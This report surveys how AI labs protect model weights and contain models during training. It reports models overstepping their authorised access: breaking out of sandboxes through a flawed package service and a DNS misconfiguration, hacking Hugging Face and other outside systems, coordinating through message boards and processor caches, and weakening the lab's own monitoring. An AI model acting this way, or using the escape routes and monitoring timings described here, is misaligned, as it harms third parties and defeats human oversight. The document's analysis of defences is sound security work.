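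Anthropic asked chip designers to build confidential computing into their hardware, as OpenAI had done a year earlier. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes later chips that can protect up to eight linked accelerators and encrypt the links between them. Frontier models need these links because they are too large for a single accelerator, but the 2025 paper left the links out of scope. NVIDIA reported speeds of up to 98 percent of normal in its own benchmarks. Workloads that constantly move small pieces of data between processor and accelerator slow down more, because the hardware must encrypt each transfer.

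### Risks in the paper

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separated "systemic" risks, which a lab inherits from the hardware and the cloud, from "introduced" risks, which come from how it builds its own system.

| Inherited from hardware and cloud | Introduced by the lab's design |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the processor's memory protection, including leaks through timing and physical attacks | Starting a TEE without checking that it holds the right program, or leaving debugging on |
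| Flaws in the hypervisor that break isolation or allow forged reports | Bugs in the trusted program, or unnecessary software inside it |
| Flaws in the accelerator's confidential mode | Failing to switch on the accelerator's protections |
| Components that someone tampered with before delivery | A compromised build system that inserts malicious code into the trusted program |
| Broken cryptography, or theft of the keys that sign attestation reports | Key server rules that let too many people or programs decrypt the weights |

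A lab can find and fix the problems in the right-hand column through code review and commissioned break-in attempts. For those in the left-hand column, it mostly depends on its suppliers. It can install patches quickly and, at SL5, employ specialists to look for unknown flaws in the components it buys, but it can't redesign the processor.

One introduced risk is an outdated list of approved software on the key server, which can let an attacker reach the weights even when attestation works correctly. Labs therefore need to maintain the list as carefully as the software itself. For example, a lab might find a serious bug in version 3 of its loader and replace it with version 4, but forget to remove version 3 from the list. An attacker who controls a server could then start version 3. Its attestation report would be genuine, so the key server would release the key, and the attacker could use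 the known bug to reach the weights.

If the lab compiles the trusted program alone, the cloud provider and the user can't be sure that it matches the source code they read. The paper recommends making the build reproducible, using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or having an independent third party build and check the program.

The design also protects weights only while a model serves requests. An attacker could still steal them from a careless backup or a copy on a research cluster, where staff load checkpoints every day. For models that need SL4 or SL5, the paper raised the possibility of also training inside a TEE, so that even the lab never holds a readable copy of its weights, but it did not work out a design. Irregular presented the paper as going further than RAND's brief directions on confidential computing. That is true for inference, but most of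 a lab's exposure before release lies outside inference.

### Research in 2025, products in 2026

In its post, Anthropic called the design "just a sketch of our research" and said it was too early to forecast features. The company also said it was working on an implementation for its own use. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced since then that Claude's weights run under this protection, so it is unclear whether the company built it without saying so, built part of it or dropped the work.

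Anthropic's next major privacy product, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, protects stored data but doesn't hide prompts from Anthropic's servers while the model is running. Anthropic had begun keeping prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days because it found that sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Under the new system, which opened for early access in November 2026, customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic software periodically scans the records and alerts the customer to possible attacks. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the underlying text.

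The same month, OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of customers. The service uses "attested confidential environments," according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it built the service or who was testing it, and that the company was acquiring more confidential computing capacity. OpenAI has promised customers that it can't see their data, but so far it has published less about how this works than Anthropic published about a system that Anthropic may never have deployed.

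A lab that can't read prompts can't have staff check them for misuse. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argued that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards as well as privacy. One way to do this is to run the safety checks inside the TEE. Anthropic's 2025 post suggested that the trusted loader might refuse to run a request without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens text for dangerous content. Attestation could then show outsiders that the screening was in place. Staff investigating a subtle case would still have less information.

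### Designs that outsiders can check

OpenAI's 2024 architecture post said that several people must approve access to stored weights. Readers can't test this claim, and they wouldn't notice if OpenAI dropped the rule. With an attested service, the customer's software checks a fingerprint of the server's software before sending anything, and the connection fails if the fingerprint doesn't match. The customer doesn't have to trust the company as much, because this checks part of the company's claim every time. How much trust is still needed depends on what the company has released, since a fingerprint is useful only to someone who can find out what software it identifies. The services from Apple, Meta, Google and Cohere differ mainly in what the companies have released.

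Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple records the server software in a public transparency log, a list to which entries can be added but not quietly removed. Its devices send data only to servers that run listed software, so a special version made to target one user would have to appear in the log. Apple has also released source code for some security-critical components and a virtual environment in which researchers can run the software, and it pays bounties for flaws. As of late 2025, its builds were not fully reproducible, so researchers could not confirm that the published code exactly matched the servers' software.

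Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, has had two detailed outside audits. The security firm Trail of Bits found, as Gloria Z noted, that the attestation record left out settings that could change the system's behavior. The firm also reported that Meta's server could give a particular user a distinct encryption key, which might help identify that person, although the standard Meta was using requires protection against this. It rated the lack of reproducible builds high-severity because a tiny change to one program could add a backdoor. Meta has made partial progress on that finding. The published flaws are a poor reason to trust Meta's design less than designs that nobody has examined in public.

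Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators alongside an AMD-based trusted execution environment (TEE). According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025), the servers check one another's attestation before exchanging data, third-party relays hide the user's IP address, and the system discards inputs and results when a session ends. The servers compare each other's reports against Google's internal reference values. This can stop a tampered server from joining the system, but outsiders can't judge what the values represent. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for confidential language model servers, found Google's assurances difficult to verify because the code is closed and no compiled program is available for inspection. It also called Anthropic's 2025 paper a high-level overview with nothing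 that others could deploy.

Google commissioned a review by the security firm NCC Group and published a summary. The reviewers found a timing leak in the relays that could reveal users' identities under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes any one person hard to pick out.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers an encrypted version of its Model Vault service. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the connection ends inside a TEE made up of a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA accelerator, and the customer's software checks the attestation before it sends data. Cohere lists what the customer must trust and what they don't need to trust, and includes itself in the second list. Its build pipeline, runtime policies and the software packages inside the virtual machine are open source, and the virtual machine's build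 is reproducible. Some low-level firmware from the chip maker and the cloud platform is closed source, so attestation can confirm its version but outsiders can't read its code. The page mentions no audit or bounty.

| Service | What outsiders can inspect | Can they rebuild the running software? | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Some source code and a research environment | Not fully, as of late 2025 | Bug bounty |
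| Meta Private Processing | Audit reports | Not fully, as of late 2025 | Two audits, one by Trail of Bits |
| Google Private AI Compute | Summary of an audit | No | NCC Group |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Source code for most of the trusted software | Yes, according to Cohere, apart from vendor firmware | None mentioned |

Of the four services, Cohere's gives customers the most to check and Google's the least, while Meta has published the most criticism of its own system. Open code doesn't help much until someone competent reads it, so Cohere's advantage may be smaller in practice. The companies' promises about these services are mainly to users and cover prompts and messages. None of the services lets outsiders check how the company protects other copies of its model weights.

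### Physical attacks on the hardware

All of these guarantees depend on the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways for other software on the same machine to infer protected data from side effects such as timing. Manufacturers have patched many of these flaws, but physical attacks are harder to patch. In 2025 researchers defeated protections in Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing by placing less than $1,000 of commercial equipment between a processor and its memory. These systems are vulnerable partly because some of them encrypt identical data at the same memory location the same way each time, which keeps the hardware fast but gives an observer patterns to study.

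Manufacturers mostly exclude physical attacks from their threat models. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", and AMD excludes certain attacks on the integrity of memory. Cohere lists deep physical access as a remaining risk. The exclusion made sense when the main worry was a curious administrator with remote access, and locked cages and cameras still keep most people away from the machines. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that at RAND's top two security levels, a TEE must include protection against physical attack.

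The damage can spread beyond the machine an attacker touches. Anyone who extracts a chip's attestation key, or can get a new key certified, can sign reports that a verifier would accept as genuine, even though the software they describe isn't running and the hardware offers no protection. Trail of Bits described a related danger in Meta's system, whose attestation reports lacked a fresh random number. An attacker who physically extracted a connection key from one server could have kept using that server's old report. Meta has since fixed this.

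Prompts are easier to protect from such an attack than weights. Apple inspects its servers during manufacture, with X-ray and optical scans of the circuit boards, and samples them again after installation. Its relays are meant to prevent anyone from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine, so that an attacker gets only the requests that happen to arrive there. Under a design like Anthropic's, by contrast, one forged report that satisfies the key server would release the key to the whole model. Anthropic suggested that the trusted loader might one day limit outbound bandwidth, which would slow a thief who had broken into the server remotely but not one who had used a forged report to decrypt a stolen copy elsewhere.

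The risk of physical attack is greatest when the customer owns the data center. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture in which a lab delivers its encrypted model to a customer's data center, and a key service releases the decryption key only after attestation. NVIDIA says this lets the lab keep exclusive control of its weights while the customer keeps its data on site. But the customer has unlimited physical access to the machines, so the lab depends on the customer not trying the kind of physical attack that NVIDIA leaves out of scope.

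## Training environments cut off from the internet

Most of the designs described so far keep people away from model weights and user data. After AI agents broke into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026, labs also had to protect outsiders from the models they were training.

The problem is most serious in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. Many of these tasks require tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model using them is unfinished and, as OpenAI acknowledged in its October 23, 2026 post *Securing our frontier model training environment*, may not have completed its safety training. If the model gets a high score by finding the answer on someone else's server, training can reinforce that behavior too.

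### From keeping thieves out to keeping models in

OpenAI had already argued in May 2024 for "flexible network isolation," which would let AI systems work apart from the internet. It preferred this term to "airgap," which it considered too vague for services that depend on connections. The purpose then was to keep attackers out. By 2026 OpenAI was using the same idea to contain its own models, and controls that work well against theft don't always help with this.

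| Control | Against a thief who wants the weights | Against a model that misuses its tools |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party approval | Stops one employee or one stolen account from opening the file | Little effect, because the model is already running with permission |
| Bandwidth limit | Can delay a copy of several terabytes by days | Almost no effect, because a harmful request can be tiny |
| List of approved destinations | Blocks uploads to the thief's server | Helps only if no approved service can be used to reach the internet |
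| Sandbox | Contains malicious software in one experiment | The main barrier, because the model writes the code that runs inside it |

A bandwidth limit of 10 megabits per second would delay stolen weights for days or weeks, but a 500-byte request to an outside website would get through in less than a thousandth of a second.

Training also produces far more attempts than a human attacker could make. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in the sandbox, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. With a second barrier that is equally strong and fails independently, the chance that any of those attempts gets through both falls to about 0.01 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the designs of 2026 rely so heavily on separate layers. The benefit depends on the barriers failing independently, and one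 badly configured service can open a way past several at once.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, along with four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models were taking a test of their hacking ability called ExploitGym. They were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

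The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it could connect to Artifactory, a third-party product that supplied software packages, because models needed to install some for their tasks. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online. OpenAI's 2024 design had relied on a short list of permitted connections, and in this case the models reached the internet through a permitted connection.

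One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. OpenAI also disclosed that it had switched off internet access for only some tasks.

Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its records after the incident and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real third-party systems during security tests. It also reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real website and changed its database.

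### August 18: isolating workloads and networks

OpenAI published its first redesign a month later. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it attributed the changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Earlier in August, OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, which included isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights.

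Much of the August 18 post concerns the rule that taking over one workload or supporting service must not be enough to give an attacker, or a model, access to the internet or to other internal networks. The setup in the Hugging Face incident would have broken this rule, since a flaw in one supporting service was enough to get the models online. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and began using its own models to run simulated attacks on the new boundaries.

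OpenAI also extended the sandbox requirement beyond code that a model writes to ordinary software that someone could compromise through the model's output. For example, if a grading program with a bug runs outside the sandbox and opens a malformed file that the model produced, the model's code might run outside the sandbox too. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to Astra, to models specialized in cybersecurity and to all other cyber-related work.

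The cost in paused work was considerable:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time.
- It paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- On August 18 its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and a "significant number" of workloads were waiting to move to the new environment. Safety and alignment research moved first.

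OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it didn't give the number of paused workloads or a date for finishing the move. It also didn't name the sandbox technology or define the strictest level precisely enough for another lab to copy it. It said it had "started implementing" the new requirements, so readers could not tell which were already in force. OpenAI may have had good reason to keep some of this from attackers, but the number of paused workloads would have revealed little about its defenses and would have let outsiders see how far the work had progressed.

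### The lapse of September 20

By September OpenAI had gone further and removed live internet access for all frontier models in training. The models trained in an offline environment, where they used stored copies of web content. On September 20, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited outside access, which it used to contact another company's chatbot.

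OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes a model that found a way outside "this offline world," so the offline environment already existed when this lapse occurred. Some coverage in October instead presented the environment as OpenAI's response to the lapse.

The lapse is OpenAI's own evidence that its first redesign was incomplete. Less than five weeks earlier, the company had announced that one compromised workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet. A misconfiguration is not quite the same as a compromise, so OpenAI may not have technically broken that rule, but a mistake in one supporting service still had the effect the rule was meant to prevent.

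Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received an urgent alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first answer, but the model carried on for almost two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and restarted RL training and internal use of frontier models for research on October 1, after 11 days.

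OpenAI's leaders wrote in a November 30 essay that the pause came at a "real competitive cost," according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They added that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

While training was still stopped, OpenAI published guidelines for its own and other labs' RL training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured safety documentation before any such run continues. In advice directly relevant to the lapse, OpenAI recommended testing every service that a model could access during training, such as the stored copy of the internet, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommended using checkpoints from the training run as the attackers, after a safety analysis, so that the tests keep up with the model.

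### October 23: an offline copy of the web

OpenAI explained the repaired design three weeks after the restart. The design is stricter in principle than a ban on internet use. It limits an agent to the resources it is authorized to use, and the infrastructure has to enforce that boundary even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it," according to a passage quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). A rule that depends on the model's cooperation doesn't meet this standard.

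OpenAI sells agents that search, browse and use applications, so its models need to practice these skills in training, even though removing web tasks would be the simplest way to enforce such a boundary. OpenAI therefore collected a large amount of web content in advance, indexed it and stored it. Models search this index and open the stored pages. The environment also includes simulated websites, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). These are useful for tasks such as filling in a form or placing an order, because a saved page can't process what the model submits.

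An offline web has to work without fetching pages from the live internet. Many ordinary web caches fetch a page from the live site when they don't have it stored, which would let a model in training send information out by putting it in the address it requests. A safe cache returns an error instead, so the model sometimes fails a task because a page is missing. Stored pages also go out of date, which makes it harder to practice tasks that depend on current information.

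OpenAI put several barriers around the model:

1. A sandbox restricts which resources and privileges the model's code can use.
2. A lightweight virtual machine surrounds the sandbox and separates it from the physical computer underneath.
3. Network and cloud restrictions block the route from the cluster to the internet.

The design also lets each agent communicate only with agents it is authorized to contact. Labs had learned to take this restriction seriously because models in earlier incidents had cooperated through obscure online message boards, according to InfoCom.

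The cluster as a whole is not air-gapped. 程 reported that OpenAI judged complete physical separation impractical for now because it needs outside services to run and track experiments. It cut the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Researchers still run their experiments remotely, but their models can access only the offline environment. An unnamed OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom said that simply disconnecting is difficult because thousands of researchers build, change and test these environments, and training draws on many different tools. Mistakes therefore matter most in the remaining connections, as the one in September showed.

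OpenAI tested the design with its own models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an unreleased frontier model. It gave teams of agents three goals: reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or contact an agent they were supposed to be isolated from. It also gave them the infrastructure's source code, configuration and documentation. This made the test more demanding than an ordinary break-in exercise, where attackers usually have to discover how the system works. The agents found weaknesses in several layers, and OpenAI says it reported these to the suppliers concerned and fixed them.

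The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, which 程 valued at tens of millions of yuan, or several million U.S. dollars. A company of OpenAI's size can afford that, but the cost recurs. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous testing, and Clubic reported that the company now requires a simulated attack before each frontier training run. Repeating the test makes sense because the attackers improve along with the models, so a sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor a few months later.

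OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access," but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out that the company didn't explain which improvements would be enough. OpenAI also wrote that live access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation," which allows for some tests with a live connection. The models had reached Hugging Face during a test, not a training run.

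### November 18: from research to deployment

An offline environment protects outsiders only while the model stays in it. OpenAI's next post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), covers what happens when a model leaves. OpenAI divided a model's life into three stages and required a safety review before a model moves to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
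| Research | Researchers who train and test it | Sandboxes, network isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | The model's alignment, controls on the surrounding system and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment and system controls, adapted to wider access |

The biggest change comes when a model moves from research to internal deployment. An employee can then give it access to much of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The strict boundary around the training cluster no longer applies, so the company depends much more on the model behaving as intended. This compromise is necessary because a model confined to stored web pages couldn't do most office work. But if the company misjudges a model's alignment early on, a misaligned model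 could have access to the internet and the company's own network before any customer has used it.

In early October, two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the company's own monitoring software, Clubic reported. OpenAI concluded that the agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to do so. The offline training environment could not have prevented this, since neither agent was in training.

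OpenAI also announced a shutdown system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't need to build a separate off switch for each project. This is a clear improvement on a manual shutdown, but the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide to give the order. In September staff had the alert early, so much of the delay may have come from deciding what to do.

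This post announced no new halt to training, but the downside was slower releases. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it was holding back until the model met the company's safety standards. OpenAI also reported that a single misconfiguration had led to the 11-day stop, a more candid explanation than companies often give for such failures.

The post is less definite about who decides that a model is ready to move on. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording does not commit the company to reviewing every model. The description of the network is also imprecise. OpenAI wrote that its perimeters cut "the entire cluster off from the internet," although it had explained in October that some outside connections remain. The claim is best understood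 as covering the routes available to a model, rather than as describing an air gap.

### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic described its response to its own incidents in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Kovacs (2026) reported the response and the company's new privacy product for customers in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had stopped work where a model could do the most damage, and the length of the pause suggests that the problem needed more than a quick change of settings.

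In October, about two weeks before OpenAI's post, Anthropic also restricted internet access, but accounts differ on how far it went. Clubic reported that the company had cut off all its internal evaluations, while InfoCom described limits that Anthropic had begun to place on its newest and most capable models. These could be two parts of one policy. But if Anthropic cut access only for evaluations, a model in training might still reach the live web. If it restricted only its newest models, older ones could still do harm, and the models in the three cases it disclosed in July are older than those it was developing in October.

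At the end of November, Anthropic also delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it in the meantime, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The limit on employees' use covers the same stage as OpenAI's November post, after a model leaves the research environment but before it reaches customers. Anthropic planned to try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones, so that staff would have time to find problems before the model could pass them on.

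The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own reason to rebuild its test environment. In August it reportedly disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken 19 unauthorized actions online across ten rounds of tests. On October 1, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and "the work that remains." Like OpenAI in August, it acknowledged that its rebuild was unfinished.

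Of the three organizations, OpenAI has disclosed the most. It named its layers, described how it tested them and gave the dates on which it stopped and restarted training. Reporting on Anthropic's changes gives more detail about which work stopped and which models lost access than about the barriers that now contain those models. It is therefore hard to judge whether Anthropic's environment is weaker than OpenAI's or just less fully described.

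Cutting off internet access also makes AISI's tests less realistic, a problem that a lab can partly avoid in training by using stored pages and accepting that the model learns a little less about the live web. AISI needs conditions close to real ones to find out what a model could do to real systems, which is why it had deliberately switched on internet access in one of its earlier tests. Removing the connection makes the test safer for everyone else, but it may also make the model look less dangerous than it is. A realistic simulation can reduce this problem, but someone has to build it, and a capable model may notice that it isn't real.

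## What a published design tells an attacker

When OpenAI tested its offline training environment in 2026, it gave the attacking agents the environment's code and configuration, so it was testing against attackers who already knew the design. Most attackers start with much less information and have to work out which products a company uses, who approves access to each system, and how quickly someone would notice them. A wrong guess can set off an alarm. A published design can give them some of this information.

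### Six kinds of information

General principles help an attacker least. OpenAI wrote in a statement on cyber resilience that it combines access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls and monitoring with threat intelligence and insider-risk programs. A competent attacker would assume all of this about any large technology company, and the statement is general enough that it will stay accurate for years. The six measures that OpenAI called for in May 2024 were even less useful because a reader couldn't tell which of them the company already had.

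A published design saves an attacker more effort if it names products. OpenAI's June 2024 post named Azure, Entra ID, Kubernetes and gVisor, which anyone can study without accessing OpenAI's network. An attacker who knows the products also knows which security announcements to follow, because customers remain exposed to a newly announced flaw until they install the fix. Companies replace such products slowly, so a list of names can stay mostly right for years, whereas any single flaw is useful for a much shorter time, sometimes only days.

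Organizational facts, such as who approves requests, which partners have access and who works on security, mainly help someone who plans to deceive or recruit people. OpenAI's June 2024 post named nine contributors and the company's internal access tool. Staff lists go out of date within a few years as people change jobs, and professional networking sites offer similar lists anyway. Approval rules last longer, but publishing them may deter an attacker by showing that one stolen account won't open the weights. The partners' identities are probably the most useful of these facts, because a partner may be much easier to break into than the lab and may have access to the same model.

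Exact limits are the easiest for an attacker to plan around. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected worrying behavior by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. The whole process should therefore take at most an hour.

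An hour is far too long to stop a single harmful request, but a thief copying weights at 100 megabits per second, the limit assumed in the earlier example, would get out only 45 gigabytes in that time, or 9 percent of the 4-bit copy. Published limits also go out of date faster than the rest of a published design, because a lab can change a setting in minutes without telling anyone, and they may not describe what happens in practice. eWeek reported that OpenAI would halt a flagged process immediately if staff couldn't clear it within 30 minutes, but in September a person took almost two and a half hours to stop a model that had got online.

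An admitted gap is most useful to an attacker while it is still open, so it matters a lot whether a lab fixes the gap before publishing. OpenAI has mostly fixed gaps first. In August it admitted that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. By then it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Workloads that didn't yet meet the new isolation standard were not running.

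The October post followed the same order. Business Standard reported that OpenAI's testing agents had found flaws in almost every outside service still connected to the cluster. The flaws gave the agents limited internet access. Engadget reported that agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them and found a way to signal to one another through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs on a chip share. OpenAI announced these findings together with its patches, tighter network rules and new monitoring checks. Readers learned which parts had been weak, which may suggest where to look again, but they didn't learn of any route that OpenAI knew to be open.

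Some gaps stay open because closing them would be too burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that physically separating the cluster from outside networks would mean placing research teams inside the data centers, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026). He wasn't sure that the security benefit would justify this if OpenAI did it alone. An attacker can therefore expect some connection to exist for a long time, but this doesn't identify one that an intruder could use.

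Attackers can learn from planned dates how long a weakness will last or when a valuable model will become available to partners. Such dates are rare in the published designs, and OpenAI gave none for its August migration or for restoring internet access. A date stops being useful to them once it passes, although a reader who knows the deadline was missed could infer that the weakness might still be there.

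### Eight statements from OpenAI and Anthropic

The table applies these categories to eight statements. The fourth column shows whether the information was public before the company released it, and the last shows whether another lab would need the same detail to protect itself.

| Source | Statement | Kind | Already public? | Do defenders elsewhere need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on cyber resilience | The company combines several layers of defense | General principle | Yes, this is standard advice | No |
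| OpenAI, June 2024 | gVisor isolates some higher-risk tasks | Named product | The product was, but apparently not OpenAI's use of it | It helps, since they can adopt the same product |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Opening weight storage requires multi-party approval | Organizational fact | Anthropic had described the practice in 2023 | They need the rule but not the approvers' names |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The company limits outbound bandwidth, at a level it withholds | Exact limit, withheld | The idea was, the figure wasn't | They need the method but not the figure |
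| Anthropic, May 2025 | The bandwidth limits are preliminary | Admitted gap, open at the time | Apparently not | Yes, as a warning that the control takes time |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Alerts should arrive within 30 minutes | Exact limit | Apparently not | It helps as a yardstick |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Earlier monitoring missed some runs with tools | Admitted gap, since narrowed | Apparently not | Yes, because they may have the same gap |
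| OpenAI, October 2026 | Training stays offline until safeguards improve | Planned change without a date | Apparently not | They need the reasoning but not the date |

The bandwidth limit is the clearest case for secrecy. The figure would help a thief, but another lab would gain almost nothing from it, because it has different files and traffic and must calculate its own limit. The other lab could use an account of how Anthropic separated normal traffic from suspicious traffic, but Anthropic mostly left that out.

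Anthropic took more of a risk in admitting that the limits were preliminary. For some months, a reader could infer that the control most specific to weights was still weak. But a thief who didn't know the actual limits couldn't tell how weak, and would still have had to get past several other controls.

Some of what the companies withheld would have helped defenders more than attackers. For example, a definition of the "higher-risk" tasks that OpenAI ran under gVisor in 2024 would have let another lab decide which of its own tasks needed the same treatment, whereas an attacker inside one of those tasks would soon have discovered the barrier anyway. In the August post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watches. Other labs can use that estimate to plan capacity, and it is hard to see how an attacker could exploit it.

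### What suppliers and job advertisements reveal about OpenAI

Anyone could identify much of the software OpenAI runs without reading the company's security posts. Suppliers reveal a lot of it. Cisco has publicized OpenAI's use of technology from Isovalent, which Cisco acquired in 2024, and linked to a case study about it. Isovalent's product is built on Cilium, open-source software that controls which programs on a cluster may communicate. Cilium checks each program's identity instead of its network address, so the rules still apply when the program moves to another machine.

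OpenAI's 2024 post described network rules of this general kind but didn't name the product that enforced them. Cisco's article tells an attacker which product OpenAI uses but none of its settings. It is also less clear than OpenAI's post about where the product is used, referring only to OpenAI's "critical infrastructure." Cisco also claimed that there is "no realistic way" to bypass the enforcement. That is a sales claim, and OpenAI's agents got past barriers in 2026, which is a reason to doubt any supplier who makes such a claim.

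Other suppliers and software foundations have described OpenAI's logging system in similar detail. It takes in more than 9 petabytes of logs a day, stores them in a ClickHouse database and uses Envoy, a program that routes network traffic. According to public accounts, OpenAI also used Ray, which spreads computing work across machines, to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A research paper on electricity use, written in collaboration with OpenAI, includes power readings from a typical training loop. SecurityBrief US also mentioned the company's YubiKeys in an article about a new login rule for outside users.

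These details become less useful to an attacker over time, as do product names in a lab's own posts. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in 2026 was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on some affected systems, including some that run Envoy. Someone who had discovered it first could have searched public case studies for companies that might be exposed. OpenAI told the maintainers, who released fixed versions and published a record of the flaw, so the case studies become less useful for finding targets as companies update.

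OpenAI's staff also disclose information about its systems. The June 2026 job advertisement, published two years after the architecture post, revealed more about standing privilege. Employees have given conference talks about confidential computing, and staff mentioned in a company video that OpenAI keeps its code in a single private repository. An OpenAI security engineer also posts anonymously on X about the company's training environments.

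The companies publish their designs for reasons that have little to do with security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to a model of disclosure by the law professor Peter Swire, treats the competitive motive separately from the security one. A company may keep something secret to stay ahead of rivals or publish it to attract business. Suppliers may publish to attract customers, and labs to recruit engineers. OpenAI's June 2024 post mentioned in its opening paragraphs that the company was hiring and ended with a list of open roles.

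Without OpenAI's post, an attacker would still know most of the products it lists, but not the rules, such as multi-party approval for weight storage and the default block on outbound traffic. Those rules are also the part most likely to be useful to other labs. The post also gathers scattered facts in one place, but an intruder serious enough to target a lab's weights could probably collect them in a few days.

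### When disclosure helps the attacker more

Security specialists have long disagreed about publishing designs, partly because they have different situations in mind. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to identify when each side is right. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system should be safe even if everyone knows how it works. Soldiers and spies say that loose lips sink ships, meaning that disclosure can help an enemy.

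Swire's first step was to rate any disclosure on two separate effects, how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Each can be low or high, which gives four situations:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: publication makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders who need it |

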